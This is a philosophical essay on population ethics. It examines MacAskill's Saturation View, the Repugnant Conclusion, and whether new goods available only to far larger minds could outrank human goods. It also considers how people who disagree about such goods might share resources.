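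MacAskill accepts both steps only if they leave everyone's type unchanged. In the nine-cell model, the excellent lives can be worth almost 9, and adding barely good lives makes the world very slightly better. But the second step, reducing everyone to a barely good life, moves them all into the central cell. This destroys the variety that made the first world so good, and the lives are then worth less than 1 in total, however many there are.

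This reply depends on an assumption that MacAskill calls *low-welfare confinement*. The assumption is that the most value a world of barely good lives could have, whatever their number and arrangement, is less than the most a world of better lives could have. If so, some varied population of better lives is better than *any* number of barely good ones. This is weak superiority, even though the view assigns every world a single real number and contains no lexical ranking.

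The superiority here is weak rather than strong, because one excellent life would cover so little of the space that enough barely good lives would be better. In the nine-cell model, a single life with welfare of 10 can be worth 3.75, which is more than any number of barely good lives, but only because the grid is so small. Weak superiority also depends on what already exists. If a world already had most types of excellent life in abundance but almost no barely good ones, a few barely good lives of new types might add more value than any number of further copies of the excellent ones.

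Arrhenius and Rabinowicz proved that a series of goods must break somewhere, and something similar is true here. If we lower the maximum welfare allowed in a population one step at a time, the ceiling on how good the population could be must drop at some point. In the nine-cell model, it falls abruptly from 9 to 1 as soon as welfare must be below 0.01. But if less happy experiences cover gradually smaller areas, as the full theory allows, the ceiling could fall in many small steps. Each step would then be no harder to accept than one good having a slightly higher ceiling than the next.

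The view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only for very large populations. If barely good lives could cover 1 per cent of the space and each excellent life covers at most one part in 10²⁴, we would need at least 10²² excellent lives before no number of barely good ones could be better. Ten billion excellent lives, the number in Parfit's original wording, would cover at most one part in 10¹⁴. Even if we count experiences instead of lives, and each person has a billion completely different ones, ten billion people would cover at most a thousandth of 1 per cent. Someone who finds Parfit's example repugnant must therefore still accept its conclusion, unless barely good lives cover a much smaller part of the space.

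### Is the answer built in?

Forethought offers two defences of the low-welfare confinement assumption. The first is that types, distances and areas are only devices for stating which variety is worth having, so we may choose them to fit our considered judgements, including the judgement that the Repugnant Conclusion is false. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises this approach for resting the theory on its designers' intuitions rather than on independent facts. One commenter calls the assumption an "ad hoc mathematical patch".

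Most arguments in population ethics rely on judgements about cases, so fitting a theory to our judgements isn't a mistake in itself. But if MacAskill chooses the size of the region for barely good lives to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, then avoiding it is no evidence for the theory. He has shown that someone who values variety can consistently reject the Repugnant Conclusion, but not that valuing variety gives them a reason to reject it.

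The second defence tries to give an independent reason. Barely good experiences occupy a very small range of welfare, so we might expect less variety among them. Some types of experience, such as creative insight or a sense of the sublime, may also be impossible in a barely good form, while a bicycle ride can be anywhere from wonderful to almost neutral. The point about the range of welfare is weak, because welfare isn't part of an experience's type, and a narrow range could in principle include every type there is. The point about insight is better, but it needs to apply to a large share of types, and a critic can reply that barely good experiences might come in just as many forms as wonderful ones.

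The defence is also weaker for whole lives. A person could experience every sort of ecstasy but also enough agony to make their life barely good overall, and a population of such "rollercoaster" lives could be as varied as any other. MacAskill prefers to apply the view to experiences, which means accepting that enough rollercoaster lives are better than a population of excellent ones, though he doesn't find this repugnant. Applying the view to whole lives has a different problem, which is that it could be better to help people with unusual lives than people with ordinary lives who are worse off and would benefit more.

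The ceiling on each type needs its own defence. Even if each further near-copy adds less value, their total value needn't have a limit, because a logarithm rises more and more slowly but never stops. Suppose we replace *x*/(*x* + 1) in the nine-cell model with the natural logarithm of 1 + *x*. Variety is still better, since a world with a total welfare of 600 is worth about 27.7 with one better type and about 37.4 with two. But the logarithm removes the limit on the value of barely good lives and brings back fanaticism. Once the total welfare of barely good lives exceeds about a trillion, they are better than the world with one better type, and enough of them would be better than any other world.

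Forethought explains the limit by saying that there is only so much terrain to light up. But a finite terrain limits total value only if each part of it can hold only a finite amount, and our preference for variety doesn't tell us whether that is so. We might think the millionth copy of a wonderful life adds less than the first without thinking there is a limit to what all further copies could add together. MacAskill's best reason for the ceiling is that he finds it plausible that no number of copies of one excellent life could be better than a sufficiently rich and varied world. Someone who doesn't share this judgement can value variety and still prefer the logarithm, which has no ceiling.

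### Lives we will never know about

A theory that values variety can't be separable, because how much a new life adds depends on whether similar lives already exist. On the variable-value views that Tarsney and Thomas discuss, existing lives can reduce what a new life adds even if they are completely different from it. The Saturation View limits this effect to similar lives, so if two populations cover completely separate parts of the space of possible lives, the value of both together is the sum of their values.

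The Saturation View helps with the Egyptology objection to average utilitarianism, which is that whether we should have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. On the Saturation View, the Egyptians can affect this decision only if the child's experiences would be similar to theirs, and even then the effect is negligible unless such experiences are extremely common. MacAskill adds that if exact replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, it would seem reasonable to consider this before creating another.

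The same objection can be made with lives other than the Egyptians'. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) argue in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* that a theory that adds up the average welfare of each generation escapes only the most literal version of the objection, because the value of a new life still depends on other lives that seem irrelevant. A critic could say the same about the Saturation View. One commenter on Forethought's overview points out that a deep and happy life might add almost nothing if enough distant aliens had similar ones, and that we could probably never find out whether they did. Another reader thinks that a wonderful experience can't be any less good because a clone had the same one last week.

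MacAskill can agree that the experience is just as good *for the person who has it*, since only its contribution to the world's value changes. This answers the second reader better than the first, because an altruist wants to know how much it matters whether a stranger has a good life, and that would still depend on facts about distant galaxies.

In an infinite universe, the simplest version of the view can imply, like other limits on total value, that nothing we do makes the world any better. Bostrom rejected Unification because of a very similar consequence, and Forethought accepts that our own world may be like this.

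MacAskill leans towards a version in which another good life in a fully saturated region still makes the world infinitesimally better. These infinitesimal differences only break ties between worlds with the same ordinary value. If there were any chance, however small, that some region was not yet full, slightly improving our prospects in that case would outrank any infinitesimal gain. The view would then have a small lexical ranking of its own, and tiny probabilities could again decide what we ought to do.

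### Does suffering become less bad when it is common?

If variety makes good things better, it might also make bad things worse. Forethought compares a hell where everyone suffers a different torture with one where everyone is an exact copy of the person who suffers most in the first. MacAskill is weakly inclined to think the varied hell is worse, but many people don't share this intuition. One reader imagines two tortures, one very slightly worse than the other, and says he wants less suffering and doesn't care whether it is varied.

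The view can treat suffering in several ways. If the badness of suffering adds up without limit, the ceiling on happiness again leads to non-compensation, and we would also have to devote ourselves to preventing the worst outcomes even if they were extremely unlikely. If the limit on suffering is further from zero than the limit on happiness, some large and varied population of suffering lives would still be too bad for any amount of happiness to outweigh. This no longer follows if the two limits are equally far from zero, but any limit on suffering leads to what MacAskill calls the "cheap suffering" problem.

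Separate bounded views have the same problem, because they imply that if a world already contains enough suffering, adding much more suffering along with one barely good life can make it better. On the Saturation View, this happens only when the new suffering is similar to what already exists. But the torture is just as terrible for the additional victims even if others have suffered it before.

MacAskill thinks this is the strongest argument against his view, but that every view with a limit on how bad things can be has similar problems if we maximise expected value. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or to contain an enormous amount of suffering already. We can do nothing, or we can create one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. If the badness of suffering has a limit and the second universe is already close enough to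 it, the act is better than doing nothing. The problem therefore isn't unique to the Saturation View, but the example is also a reason to doubt that badness has a limit at all.

One could instead treat all suffering as a single type, so that a variety of tortures is no worse than the same amount of one torture. Forethought allows for this. But if there is still a limit to how bad that one type can be, every sort of suffering would make every other sort count for less, which seems worse than if only similar experiences affected each other this way.

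A reader also worries that the view makes suffering on factory farms count for less, since the animals' experiences may be very similar. The discount would be small if the limit on how much similar experiences can count is high enough. Nine billion chickens a year for a thousand years is about 10¹³ chickens. Even if each had a billion moments of suffering, the total would be about 10²² moments. If it takes 10³⁶ moments to get halfway to the limit, they would all count almost fully. But if good experiences have an equally high limit, a trillion copies of one happy life are worth almost as much as a trillion different happy lives. MacAskill could keep the limit for happiness low and raise only the limit for suffering, but then there would be more suffering that no amount of happiness could outweigh.

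## If scale did add new kinds of value, would they outrank the old ones, and how could anyone tell?

Suppose a planet-sized mind could have a thought that no smaller mind could, and that having it is good. We would still need to know how this good compares with friendship, pleasure and everything else we already value. Being new doesn't settle its rank, since the taste of Vegemite is new to most visitors to Australia and nobody thinks it outranks friendship.

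### When is a new good worth its cost?

Imagine a civilisation with 100 units of resources, each of which produces 1 unit of value when used for ordinary goods. The civilisation could instead use 60 of those units together to build something with a new kind of value. Doing so would give up 60 units of ordinary value, so the new thing is worth building only if its value is more than 60. That threshold rises if the project might fail and leave nothing behind. With a 1 per cent chance of success, it is 6,000.

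| Value of the new good | Build it if success is certain? | Build it at a 1 per cent chance of success? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | No (90 against 100) | No (40.5 against 100) |
| 1,000 | Yes (1,040 against 100) | No (50 against 100) |
| 10,000 | Yes (10,040 against 100) | Yes (140 against 100) |
| Strongly superior to ordinary goods | Yes, however little of it there is | Yes, on a lexical ranking of prospects |

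A new good worth 1,000 units of ordinary value doesn't outrank the old ones, because 1,001 units of ordinary value are better. But suppose a civilisation could use its 6,000 units of resources to produce either 100 of these new goods, worth 100,000 in total, or ordinary goods worth 6,000. It could then have reason to devote almost all its resources to the new good, even though that good isn't even weakly superior to anything.

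If the new good is strongly superior, its size doesn't matter. On a lexical ranking of prospects, an expected (0.01, 40) is better than a certain (0, 100), so the civilisation should attempt the project even at a 1 per cent chance of success. If using the other 40 units would raise that chance to 1.1 per cent, then (0.011, 0) is better still, and the civilisation should produce no ordinary goods.

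Weak superiority doesn't imply this. Suppose the first 100 units of ordinary goods are worth about 1 each, but no amount of them could be worth more than 1,000 in total. If each new good adds 50, then 21 of them are better than any amount of ordinary goods. But with 100 units of resources we can build only one, and it would replace ordinary goods worth about 60. We shouldn't build it, even though the new good is weakly superior.

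### Are we the oysters?

Someone who prefers Haydn's life to an oyster's life of any length has a reason to suspect that new goods would outrank ours. We can call it the *parity argument*:

1. Enough of the goods in human lives is better than any amount of an oyster's pleasure.
2. The goods of a far larger mind would stand to ours as ours stand to the oyster's.
3. So enough of the larger mind's goods would be better than any amount of ours.

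Imagining a mind that exceeds ours in size by as much as ours exceeds a nematode's isn't enough to support the second premise. We chose Haydn's life for its music and friendships, regardless of how many neurons his brain had.

We can use Nebel's pairs of numbers to see what the premise requires. The oyster has none of the important component of welfare. If a human life has 1 unit of it and the larger mind has a million, then 1,000,001 human lives are better than the larger mind's life, because the important component adds up across lives. The parity argument's conclusion requires a third number, listed first, that takes priority over the other two and is zero for every human. If the larger mind is at (1, 0, 0) and a human life is at (0, 1, 10), no number of human lives would be as good as the larger mind's life.

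So the larger mind must have some good that we lack completely, and lacking it must be as serious as lacking love and understanding. The second condition matters because we also completely lack a bat's ability to find its way by echoes, and whatever is good about having it, but nobody concludes that a bat's life is better than any number of human lives.

One could accept the parity argument. This is easier if the superiority is only weak, because a modest amount of the larger mind's good could still be worth less than a few human lives. Accepting it also wouldn't imply that anyone may harm humans to create such a mind, since we can rank outcomes this way and still hold that humans have rights. Still, it is hard to believe that the joys of everyone who has ever lived couldn't add up to something as good as one mind's thoughts. But anyone who objects on these grounds would have to explain why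 an advocate for oysters couldn't make the same complaint about us.

Another response is to deny the first premise, as McTaggart did. If a long enough oyster life would be better than Haydn's, then we have no precedent for thinking that a larger mind would outrank us. This is the simplest response, but anyone who takes the same view of populations has to accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

The remaining response is that love, understanding and moral agency may be the highest kinds of good, so that a larger mind could only have more of them. This would resemble Buchanan's view that moral status has no level above personhood. The ranking is suspiciously convenient, since the humans drawing it up have put their own goods at the top. A defender could reply that these goods are very general, and that whatever a larger mind grasps will be a form of understanding. But a broad enough label will make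 any new good look like more of an old one, just as a hedonist could claim that Haydn merely had more pleasure than the oyster.

### A ladder with no top

If the parity argument works once, it may work again. A still larger mind might stand to the first mind as the first stands to us, and so on, in an endless series of ever higher kinds of value.

Suppose that the kinds of value have ranks 0, 1, 2 and so on, that each is strongly superior to every kind below it, and that making one good of rank *n* takes 10ⁿ units of resources. With 2,500 units, the best plan is to make two goods of rank 3, which take 1,000 units each, and use the remaining 500 to make five goods of rank 2. In the same way, the digits of any total show how many goods of each rank to make. Every tenfold increase in resources lets the civilisation create a kind of good that outranks everything it could have made before.

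Value depends on scale much more strongly here than any formula with a single number can express, which makes it hard to know when to stop saving. Suppose that unspent resources grow tenfold every century. Waiting another century would then always be better than spending everything now, because the next rung outranks all the goods available today. But a civilisation that always waited would never produce anything. Value that merely grows without limit can lead to the same problem, but in that case large enough losses from waiting could justify spending now, whereas on the ladder no loss of lower goods could.

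Uncertainty causes a different problem. A lexical comparison starts with the highest rank of good on which two options differ. If each option leads for certain to goods of finitely many ranks, there is always such a rank. But if there are infinitely many ranks, two policies might give different chances of reaching every one, with one policy doing better on the even ranks and the other on the odd ranks. There is then no highest rank on which they differ, so the comparison cannot start.

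Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) points out that the most widely accepted physical theories seem to imply that the matter and energy in the accessible universe can be arranged in only finitely many ways. If value depends only on that arrangement, then there is a highest kind of value anyone could reach, even if a still higher kind is conceivable, and comparisons can start from there. But the number of arrangements is enormous, so the highest reachable kind could be far beyond anything we can imagine, and the slightest chance of reaching it would still outrank everything below it.

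### One gram at a time

The parity argument compares vastly different minds, but we can connect them by small steps. A human brain weighs about 1,400 grams. We can start with the best mind that anyone could make from 1,400 grams of matter, then take the best from 1,401 grams, and so on up to a billion grams, or 1,000 tonnes. If the heaviest mind has some new good that the lightest lacks entirely, then at some step a single extra gram must take us from none of that good to some.

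If the new good is strongly superior, one mind with this extra gram is better than any number of minds that weigh a gram less, assuming that the gram makes nothing else worse. This isn't absurd for every good, since a radio can be silent because it lacks a gram of copper wire. But each mind in the sequence is the best possible one for its weight, so its designers can leave out whatever matters least. Suppose that the new good is the ability to see the whole of an enormous proof at once. A mind that weighs a gram less might see everything except one line. It's hard to believe that one mind seeing the whole proof is better than any number of minds seeing all but that line.

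Weak superiority need not make any gram decisive in this way. The first mind to have the new good might have so little of it that this mind is only slightly better than the one before. As in other sequences, there may still be a weak break between two neighbours, but it could just mean that the combined value of the heavier minds has a very slightly higher upper limit. As before, accepting this usually means giving up separability.

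Nobody would know which gram would cross the threshold. If it were equally likely to be any of the billion or so, each gram would add about one in a billion to the chance of getting the new good. On a lexical ranking of prospects, even that small increase is better than any other use of the gram. Someone who accepts such a ranking and thinks the new good is strongly superior would therefore have to keep adding matter until she was certain she had passed the threshold.

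### Judging goods that nobody has had

We can't use Mill's test to learn in advance whether the new good would be superior, because nobody has experienced a good that only larger minds can have.

We can still ask people to choose between familiar experiences and the best possible ones. Forethought describes a choice between ten years as good throughout as the best experiences of your life, and three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Ten years contain about 1,200 three-day periods, so if you choose the ten years, you seem to think that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best you have had. If you thought the best possible experience was strongly superior, you should choose the three days, even if they were only three seconds.

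Forethought thinks the ten years are better, or at least that the answer is unclear. It also reports that in informal polls, people generally wouldn't accept a 50 per cent chance of death in exchange for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. This counts a little against superiority. But people may simply be afraid of dying, and Forethought acknowledges that we may lack imagination. When we try to picture an experience beyond all human ones, we probably picture a somewhat better version of our own best experiences.

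The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a similar problem for the decision to have a first child in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015). She argues that if you decide by imagining what being a parent would be like for you, your choice isn't rational, whichever option you choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that transformative experiences teach us what something is like, which we couldn't have learned otherwise, and change what we care about. If we can't know what an experience will be like, we can't assign it a value to use in calculating expected value.

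Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that unfamiliar experiences resemble familiar ones, often closely enough for us to estimate their value. For example, someone who has eaten red and green grapes can make a good guess about a yellow one. Such comparisons help less with an entirely new kind of good, because the more a good resembles what we know, the better we can judge it but the less reason we have to call it a new kind.

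The three philosophers also imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience but can't describe it. It seems rational to look, even though you don't know what the experience will be like. Paul answers that people making major decisions about their own lives want to choose based on what the experience will be like for them, which they can't learn from other people's reports. Her answer has less force when a civilisation is deciding what kinds of minds to create, because the question is then how good those minds' lives would be, and nobody has to imagine living one.

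But no group of people has already had this experience. Even if one had, their report that it was good wouldn't show that it outranked a lifetime of friendship. They would have to report that they wouldn't exchange it for *any* amount of friendship, and we would then doubt their judgment about unlimited quantities, as we doubted that of Mill's judges.

Perhaps someone could become a judge by gradually growing into a larger mind. At each stage she would remember the one before, so she could compare the two. But she might find each stage only slightly better than the last, and a series of such judgements wouldn't show that the final stage outranks any amount of the first. By the end, she might remember human life as poorly as we remember infancy. And if she wouldn't give up her new thoughts for any amount of human love, she may have lost her taste for love rather than discovered that the thoughts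 are better.

### Could unknown goods already be among our values?

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom suggests that we may already value some goods that we can't yet appreciate. He relies on David Lewis's theory, first published in 1989, that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions (*Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis 2009). In Bostrom's version, something is a value if we would *want to want* it under conditions that include being perfectly acquainted with it and thinking about it as clearly as possible.

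On this theory, what we want now is a poor guide to our values. Someone who has never heard music may have no desire for it, but if she would want to want it after hearing it, music is already a value for her. Similarly, goods that require a much larger mind could be values for us now, although we lack the faculties to become acquainted with them.

Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, objects that the unknown can't give us reasons. He allows that we needn't know exactly what an activity is like to have a reason to try it. He might try kite-surfing, for example, because it is safe and fun and he likes flying. But he thinks the posthuman future is too unpredictable to give us such reasons, since people would make countless different choices about how to change themselves.

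Vaccari's objection is too strong as a general rule, because the mystery box shows that we can have good reasons to seek an experience we can't describe. And Bostrom claims only that we can make out some of the nearer posthuman possibilities, such as longer and healthier lives. But these mostly contain familiar goods. Claiming that a new kind of good outranks the familiar ones requires evidence about the more distant possibilities, where the objection is much more persuasive.

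Lewis's theory has trouble with the distant possibilities too. To become perfectly acquainted with a planet-sized mind's thoughts, we might have to turn into a planet-sized mind, and then it's unclear whether the disposition to value those thoughts is ours. An oyster would presumably love music if we rebuilt it as a human, but this doesn't make music a value for oysters. Lewis himself lists who "we" are among the questions his definition has to answer.

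The theory also has to deal with people who would still disagree under ideal conditions, which Egan (2012) describes in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* as a recurring problem for theories of this type. Suppose two people become perfectly acquainted with both love and the new good. One wouldn't give up the new good for any amount of love, while the other would give it up for a year of love. The new good may be a value for both, but the theory doesn't give it a single rank unless we say whose ideal judgement counts.

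### Would better reasoning settle the ranking?

We might hope that our descendants will work out the right ranking, perhaps with help from minds much more intelligent than ours. Whether we should expect them to succeed depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true.

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants. If they are right, a new good could outrank all of ours even if no human would ever choose it. But that doesn't guarantee that anyone would find out. If moral facts have no effect on the physical world, they don't influence what we believe, so we would need some luck to reach the right answer. If we detect goodness through empathy or introspection, minds with different capacities might detect different things, and ours might miss the new good. Even if careful reasoning is enough, we need to start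 with concepts that can lead us to the right answer.

People might also discover the right ranking and ignore it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that if moral realism is true, the correct moral view would probably strike most people as very weird. If moral beliefs motivate us automatically, people who like their lives as they are may avoid the arguments that would change their minds. If such beliefs don't motivate us automatically, people might accept the correct view without acting on it.

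Antirealists deny that there are moral facts of this kind and usually base value on what people care about. Even on this view, a strange good might outrank the goods that everyone loves, because people can be mistaken about what they care about, or come to care about new things through argument. Some people who once gave no thought to insects now think that insect lives matter a great deal.

A better antirealist argument is that our values may not extend to such unfamiliar cases. We could learn every fact about a planet-sized mind, hear every argument and still not be inclined to rank its thoughts either above or below ours. There would then be no right answer, at least for us. Its thoughts and ours would be incommensurable, like 20 years of ecstasy and 80 years of comfort.

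Even where antirealists' values do give an answer, people may reach different answers. Forethought points out that two people could become classical utilitarians and still disagree about what pleasure is, which sizes and types of brain produce it best, and which experiences are most valuable. It compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start in the same place and walk ten metres in any direction are still close, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. Most of us have done little moral reflection, so our present agreement on goods like health and freedom is weak evidence that we would agree about planet-sized minds.

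Judges could be more useful if goodness is a property of experiences that we notice directly by having them, because people who had the same experience would then tend to agree about how good it was. But Forethought adds that the best experiences might be too alien for us to have without becoming a different kind of being, just as a bat couldn't understand human life without ceasing to be a bat. We would then have to create other minds to enjoy them and decide whether to believe what those minds told us.

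### Dividing resources when people disagree

If people are likely to go on disagreeing, they will need a way to share resources. Forethought is more hopeful about sharing than about agreement. For example, most people might be satisfied with a wonderful but fairly ordinary civilisation in the Milky Way, while a minority of total utilitarians wants to use as many galaxies as possible. If the minority gets the other galaxies, each group can have a future close to the best possible by its own standards. Groups can also gain by creating something they both value. A hedonist who cares only about bliss and someone who cares mainly about wisdom could agree to create minds that are both blissful and wise.

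New goods that require scale make this harder. Suppose two groups split the 100 units of resources equally, and one wants to build a new good that takes 60 units. It can't, because it has only 50. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* predicts that if some groups put their resources to the best use and others don't, the future will have some intermediate fraction of the possible value. But if the best use needs more resources than any one group has, the fraction could be close to zero.

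The groups might solve this by trading. If the resources are reusable and the other group cares only about the next hundred years, it could use all 100 units for a century and then hand over 60. If both groups are equally patient and each wants to build a different new good that takes 60 units, they could toss a coin for the whole 100. Each would have a 50 per cent chance of getting what it thinks is the highest good, whereas an equal division would leave both with too little to build it.

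Forethought doubts that ordinary trade helps much when both sides value resources in proportion to their amount and want very particular things. Groups with similar values may find trade especially hard. Two people who care about worship but believe in different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Two groups that agree that enormous minds are the best use of matter, but disagree about what those minds should think about, may find no compromise that satisfies both.

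Another danger is that one group could threaten to create something a second group thinks is terrible unless the second group hands over resources. Forethought warns that if people carry out even a few such threats, much of the future's value could be lost. People who accept lexical rankings would be especially easy to exploit. If someone credibly threatened to reduce the chance of the highest good by one in a million, these people would have to give up any amount of lower goods to prevent it, as long as doing so didn't itself reduce that chance.

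A group could also lose the new good through a vote. If a majority sees no value in enormous minds, it might ban them, even though it would give up almost nothing by allowing them in distant galaxies. Forethought therefore thinks the way people make collective decisions could matter a great deal. It also recommends giving at least a small share of resources to views that are easy to satisfy. For example, reserving one of the billions of reachable galaxies for people who want only familiar human goods would use a tiny fraction of the total.

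This arrangement works only if each group is willing to leave the others alone. Some people may think it would be terrible to fill distant galaxies with enormous, inhuman minds. Having a galaxy of their own wouldn't satisfy them, because they object to what others build elsewhere.
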